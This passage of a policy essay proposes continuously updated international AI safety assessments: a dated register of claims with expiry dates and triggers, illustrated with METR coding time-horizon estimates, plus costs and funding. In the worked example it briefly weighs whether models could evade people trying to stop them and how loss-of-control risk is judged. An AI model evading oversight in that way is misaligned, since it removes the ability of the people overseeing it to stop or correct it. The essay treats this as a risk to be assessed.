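Important events happen between summits. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, between the New Delhi and Geneva meetings. OpenAI disclosed the security breach involving its agents two weeks after the Geneva meeting closed, when the next Dialogue was ten months away. The panel responded with its brief in September, though it released even this during the General Assembly's High-Level Week, when many leaders are in New York.

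UN leaders have also told governments not to time their decisions to the Dialogue. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, said "Do not wait" when he launched the report (United Nations, 2026). In Geneva, the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said that countries need not wait a year for the next meeting. She gave the example of Grok, an AI app that people had used to undress women in photographs. She said the feature disappeared soon after India made clear that it would not accept such a feature in its market.

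The Oxford Martin proposal dealt with this gap by linking only the annual report to the Dialogue. Working groups would also publish reports twice a year and whenever a subject became urgent. The AI Safety Report's team has tried something similar with its Key Updates. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, said at a session on the 2026 edition in New Delhi that such updates were bringing the team closer to real time (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026).

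A host's theme could also distort an assessment's scope, although there is little sign that this has happened to the AI Safety Report. India's summit was about AI's impact, and the country's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked safety closely to inclusion in the report's press release on PR Newswire. Yet the 2026 edition dropped the earlier sections on bias, privacy and the environment, which the team would more likely have kept if it had been writing to suit its host.

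The UN panel faces more direct pressure. At the June briefing, India asked it to pay as much attention to opportunities as to risks, and the European Union suggested nine subjects for briefs. The Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries, asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations. Bengio replied that it would not, because recommendations would quickly politicise the panel. The requests came too late to affect the 2026 report, but the panel's members will know about them when they write the next one.

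Ministers' attention also depends on what worries people at home. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said in New Delhi that nearly every policymaker she met was upset about harmful AI-generated images. She warned that she could lose her colleagues' attention if talks between South-East Asian countries became too theoretical. Her point is useful for choosing what to present at a meeting, but using it to decide what an assessment covers would leave out dangers that voters haven't noticed yet.

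### When lawmakers need the evidence

Legislators and regulators rarely make decisions at summits. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025. According to Tanner and colleagues, the law's incident-reporting rules draw on the AI Safety Report and a state-commissioned study. When the law was signed, the evidence in the report's 2025 edition was 298 days old. The first Key Update came out 16 days later.

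In this case, the delay may not have mattered much, because the reporting rules cover four categories of risk, and categories go out of date much more slowly than test scores. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk also appear in Chinese AI law. Lawmakers can therefore use parts of an assessment long after the summit it was written for.

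Up-to-date evidence matters more when a decision concerns particular models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. When the order was signed, the newest evidence in the 2026 AI Safety Report was six months old, and the UN report was still 29 days away. The US government has its own testers and agreements with the main developers, so it could manage without either report. Most governments have no such testers or agreements, and would have had to rely on what companies published.

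Bengio suggested in New Delhi that scientists could set out several reasonable policy options, including doing nothing, and the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. Neither report gives lawmakers this kind of help, which would be most useful while officials are drafting a bill. Drafting may happen months before or after a summit.

No publication date could suit every parliament, and even dates fixed in law can move. The duties for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment finalised that summer postponed them by 16 months, so a report timed to the original date would have come out well before they applied. A summit is therefore a reasonable date for a full report, because it is one of the few dates many governments share, but it is a poor guide to when any one of them will need the evidence.

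## What would a continuously updated AI assessment look like?

Since no publication date suits every parliament, several groups have proposed assessments that experts would revise part by part as the evidence changes. Officials could then find recently checked figures whenever they opened the assessment. Most of the proposals keep a yearly report but differ on what should happen between editions.

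### The main proposals

The first plan for a UN panel on AI was set out in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a temporary expert group, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. It included an annual report, a quarterly research digest, and ad hoc reports on new risks or gaps in governance. The digests would have covered how AI could help meet the UN's development goals, a fairly slow-moving subject. Reports on new risks had no schedule, although such risks can appear within weeks. The General Assembly later kept the annual report and the occasional briefs but dropped the digests.

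*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), the Oxford Martin proposal to release the annual report at the Global Dialogue, sets out a fuller timetable. Four working groups, covering capabilities and risks, social and economic impacts, access to AI, and the development goals, would each report every six months. Each group would publish a draft as soon as its members approved it and a final version after consulting a central committee of experts, so readers would get the evidence before that slower check was complete. A council of 40 states would approve the committee's members and could change the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds vote. A single country could not block the text, as it can at the IPCC, but a two-thirds majority of states could overrule the scientists.

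Other proposals concern how to divide the work. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) suggests that short evaluations of single subjects could complement full reviews. *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (Fournier-Tombs, The Global Observatory, 2025) proposes that outside observatories track a fixed set of measures in as many countries as possible and pass the results to the panel. Keeping the measures the same each year would let governments see whether a policy had worked.

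*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, warns that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. It calls for governments to decide in advance which observable events would trigger a rethink of their plans. One example is an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own, and another is the automation of more than half of AI research. The second would be much harder for outsiders to observe, because most of the evidence is inside AI companies.

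A trigger is useful only if somebody is ready to act on it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to examine how analysts could revise risk estimates as test results and incidents come in. It found no consensus on the best method and concluded that progress depends partly on institutions that can maintain risk models over time.

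The most detailed plan for updating the text itself comes from climate science. Chowdhary's *AI for IPCC* proposes a live web version of the IPCC's reports. A language model would extract findings from new papers, and a second model would check them against the source. Each addition would have a date, a confidence score and a link, and people would settle the uncertain cases.

| Proposal | Outputs | Who does the work | Who checks it | Resources |
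|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Annual report, quarterly digests, ad hoc reports | 30 to 50 experts | A steering committee | Unpaid members, with UN staff in support |
| Morse and colleagues | Annual report, eight group reports a year, ad hoc reports | Four groups of 15 to 20 experts | A committee of 15 to 20 experts, plus 40 governments for the annual report | Up to 100 experts, with frequent meetings |
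| The Global Observatory | Yearly measures that readers can compare | Observatories, then the UN panel | The UN panel | Existing observatories, expanded |
| Sarma and colleagues | Continuous indicators with triggers | Independent evaluators and AI companies | Outside teams that test influential forecasts | Government and philanthropic money |
| Chowdhary | A live report | Language models | A second model and people | Some of the labour that screening takes now |

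### The parts of the design

The parts of these proposals fit together, although no single proposal describes a whole system. The assessment would consist of modules, each with its own intervals. The intervals below are rough suggestions, based on how long each kind of claim usually stays accurate.

| Module | Check the figures | Reconsider the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Monthly | Quarterly |
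| Misuse and loss of control | Monthly | Quarterly, or after a trigger |
| Safeguards, laws and company policies | When a rule changes | Yearly |
| Jobs, education and other social effects | Every six months | Yearly |

The full panel would still combine the modules into one report once a year. Otherwise, the capabilities module could assume rapid progress while the jobs module assumed slow progress, and nobody would have to reconcile the two.

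The modules would draw on a public register of claims. Each entry would give the claim, its date and source, how confident the assessors are in it, and which of the assessment's conclusions depend on it. The last field would save the most trouble. When MIT disowned the preprint on scientific discovery, for example, assessors could have used such a register to find every conclusion that relied on it.

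Each entry would also have an expiry date. If a quantity doubles every d days, and readers can tolerate an error of a factor m, the entry should expire after

d × log₂(m)

days. With a doubling time of 131 days and a tolerance of 50%, that is 77 days. An expired claim may still be true, but the register would warn readers that nobody has checked it recently. A trigger would start a revision before the expiry date if important evidence arrived early.

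The version history would keep every earlier wording and the reason for each change. Readers need to know whether a figure rose because a better model came out, because somebody corrected a mistake, or because the method changed.

Numbers would get a lighter review than judgements. One person would enter a new number and another would check its source and method, which might take a few days. The full panel and outside reviewers would need several weeks for a judgement. The yearly climate figures from Forster's group are a precedent for this division. Before that group began, scientists including Corinne Le Quéré wanted the IPCC itself to update key indicators every year, according to Climate Home News' *Leading scientists pitch for annual IPCC reports*.

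The two levels are easy to confuse. Choosing a new benchmark is a judgement, even though the benchmark produces a number, so a change of method should go to the full panel. Otherwise, a small team could alter the assessment's message by changing what it measured.

### One claim, from entry to decision

The length of the coding tasks that AI can complete is a good test of the design. Nobody ran the process described below in 2026, but the measurements it uses are real.

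On 29 January, an editor enters METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours). The entry expires after 77 days, on 16 April. A result at least 50% higher (eight hours or more) triggers a check of the estimate. A result at least twice as high also puts the related risk judgements on the full panel's agenda.

Claude Opus 4.6 meets both triggers in February, with an estimate of about 14.5 hours. Two people check which tasks METR used, how it ran the model and the margin of error, which runs from 6 to 98 hours. The lower end is barely above the old estimate, but both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task would show more clearly whether the newer one is better. The checkers publish the new figure with its full range and give it low confidence. In March, METR corrects its curve-fitting mistake,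 which lowers the estimate to about 12 hours. That is still more than twice the first entry, so the question stays on the panel's agenda. The editors record the reason for the change so that readers don't think the model has become worse.

| Version | Date | Entry | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 January 2026 | About 5.3 hours | First entry |
| 2 | February 2026 | About 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 | New model |
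| 3 | March 2026 | About 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 | Correction by METR |
| 4 | 8 May 2026 | The same, with a warning that the test is unreliable above 16 hours | Limit of the test |

The panel then considers the 2026 AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. A higher score on software tasks does not overturn it, because these tasks are tidier than real work and are weak evidence of whether a model could evade people trying to stop it. But the judgement was based on models from 2025, and the newer model can probably work alone for longer. The panel could reasonably keep the judgement for the models it covered, be less confident that it applies to newer ones, and ask for better tests. It should publish a dated decision even if the judgement stays the same, so that readers know it has considered the new result.

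The fourth version shows a weakness in the triggers. To trigger another update, the estimate would have to rise by another 50%, to 18 hours, which is more than METR's test could measure reliably. Reaching the limit of a test must therefore also be a trigger, so that the panel looks for another measure.

Sarma and colleagues' trigger, a multiweek project, has the same problem. Two working weeks are about 80 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, the estimate would rise from 12 hours to 80 in about a year, but METR's January task set could not have confirmed an estimate that high. Somebody would have to watch AI systems attempt real projects, or build longer tests as METR did in November.

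The smaller trigger, a 50% increase, would also have worked in 2025. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task the best systems could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. The trigger would have required new entries at 60 and 90 minutes. Readers of the AI Safety Report had to wait until the October Key Update to learn of either change.

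### Trackers and registers that already exist

METR's list of time horizons and Epoch AI's index already work much like the numerical half of this design, adding results as new models appear rather than in editions. Neither organisation appears to send each new score to outside reviewers before publishing it, so most of the visible scrutiny comes afterwards. For METR, this has included a reanalysis of how much errors in the human task times matter, and Fithian's study of whether time horizons are a valid measure.

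Review after publication is fast and open to anyone with the skill, but nobody has a duty to do it. Critics tend to focus on famous charts, so a mistake in an obscure score may go unnoticed for years. An assessment that relied on these trackers would need its own second checker for each figure it used.

It would also need some assurance that the trackers will continue, since both organisations can pause their updates or change their methods at any time. An assessment body could pay them to keep a schedule, give notice of changes and preserve old versions. Sarma and colleagues recommend steady funding for such work outside the AI companies, partly because leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. They suggest, for example, a benchmark with new questions every month, which would make it harder for models to memorise the answers. But the new questions would have to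 be as hard as the old ones for scores from different months to be comparable.

Public registers of policies are more developed than registers of scientific claims. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, and shows who added and last updated each entry. The entry for *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2025), a British report on the market for checking AI systems, shows that a national contact point added it on 9 July 2025 and an OECD analyst updated it the same day. This is a simple form of two-person review, though readers can't tell from the dates what the analyst changed.

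METR updates its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety policies, in dated versions rather than continuously. It published the first in August 2024 and another in December 2025. An official can cite the December version unambiguously, but might have missed months of changes while waiting for it.

The AI Risk Repository, which *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* calls a living database, is a catalogue of risks based at MIT. By September 2025 it contained 1,600 risks, according to The Global Observatory, and Jackson and colleagues note that many of its entries overlap. This does little harm in a catalogue meant for researchers, but a minister can't use 1,600 entries. To keep a register of claims from growing in the same way, an editor would need the authority to merge and remove claims.

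### Who would trust it, and who would pay?

Rechecking claims on a schedule could keep continuous updating from exhausting the experts it depends on. Suppose a register holds 200 claims. Its editors recheck 40 claims about capability levels every 90 days, 60 about trends and policies every year, and 100 about mechanisms and social effects every two years. That makes 162 + 60 + 50 = 272 checks a year, or about five a week. If each check takes five hours, including a second person's time, the total is 1,360 hours a year, which is less than one full-time job.

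The main constraint is the panel's time. If a decision takes two days from each of 40 members, it takes 640 hours in total, so three decisions would take more time than all the routine checks in a year. At METR's rate, one claim alone would meet the trigger for doubling almost three times a year. The panel should therefore collect such questions for a quarterly meeting and meet at other times only in an emergency.

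Frequent updates also make it easier to overreact to one striking result. One credible result should be enough to start a review, but the panel should require a second kind of evidence before changing its judgement. Sarma and colleagues likewise put more weight on several imperfect signals than on any single measure. Requiring two independent results before acting at all would reduce false alarms but miss too many real changes. If each result has a 10% chance of being a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, requiring both cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1% but also cuts the chance of detection to 64%, so the panel would miss more than a third of real changes.

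Officials might not know which version of an assessment a policy is based on. Numbered versions at permanent addresses would mostly solve this problem, and a government could ask to be notified whenever an entry it had cited changed. Legal challenges would be harder to deal with, because a company that disliked a rule could challenge it each time a figure changed, even if the reason for the rule still held. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by citing the panel's judgements, which change less often, and putting the latest numbers in guidance.

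The most serious objection is that a text that keeps changing would lack the authority of a jointly signed report. When 40 or 100 experts sign a report, a government knows that they all endorsed the same text at the same time. Two editors updating a number can't provide that assurance. The Council on Foreign Relations has pointed out that the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual report, and an entry in a register would get even less.

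A joint text doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Velasco and colleagues describe an international assessment of agriculture, from 2005 to 2008, that involved more than 400 experts. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected its final version. Still, to keep whatever authority a joint report has, the register should label each change as the editors' work until the panel adopts it, and the yearly report should remain the text that everyone signs. The UN panel could try this without a new resolution, because governments let it write its own working rules.

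Lasting money would be harder to find. At Chowdhary's rate of €50 for an hour of research, the routine checks would cost €68,000 a year, and each decision by the full panel would cost €32,000 if its members were paid. By comparison, Chowdhary estimates that screening papers for one volume of the IPCC's sixth assessment took more than €2 million of labour. The figure for the register leaves out software, the search for new evidence and the cost of running the trackers, so the real total would be several times higher. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly concludes that, for audits inside companies, rolling reassessment responds fastest but is feasible mainly for well-resourced teams.

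The source of the money matters as much as the amount. Velasco and colleagues compare how three older bodies are funded. The UN's committee on atomic radiation has a stable but small share of the regular UN budget. Voluntary contributions let the IPCC do more but make it dependent on donors, and the biodiversity panel has to raise money constantly. A register needs modest but uninterrupted funding, so the regular budget would suit it best, with donations paying for occasional special studies. Governments could settle this in 2027, when the United Nations says they will review the agreement that led to the AI panel.

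If the money ran out anyway, the expiry dates would warn readers not to rely on old claims. Many of the living reviews of COVID-19 still looked current long after updates had stopped. In an abandoned register, most claims about AI capabilities would be marked as expired within three months.
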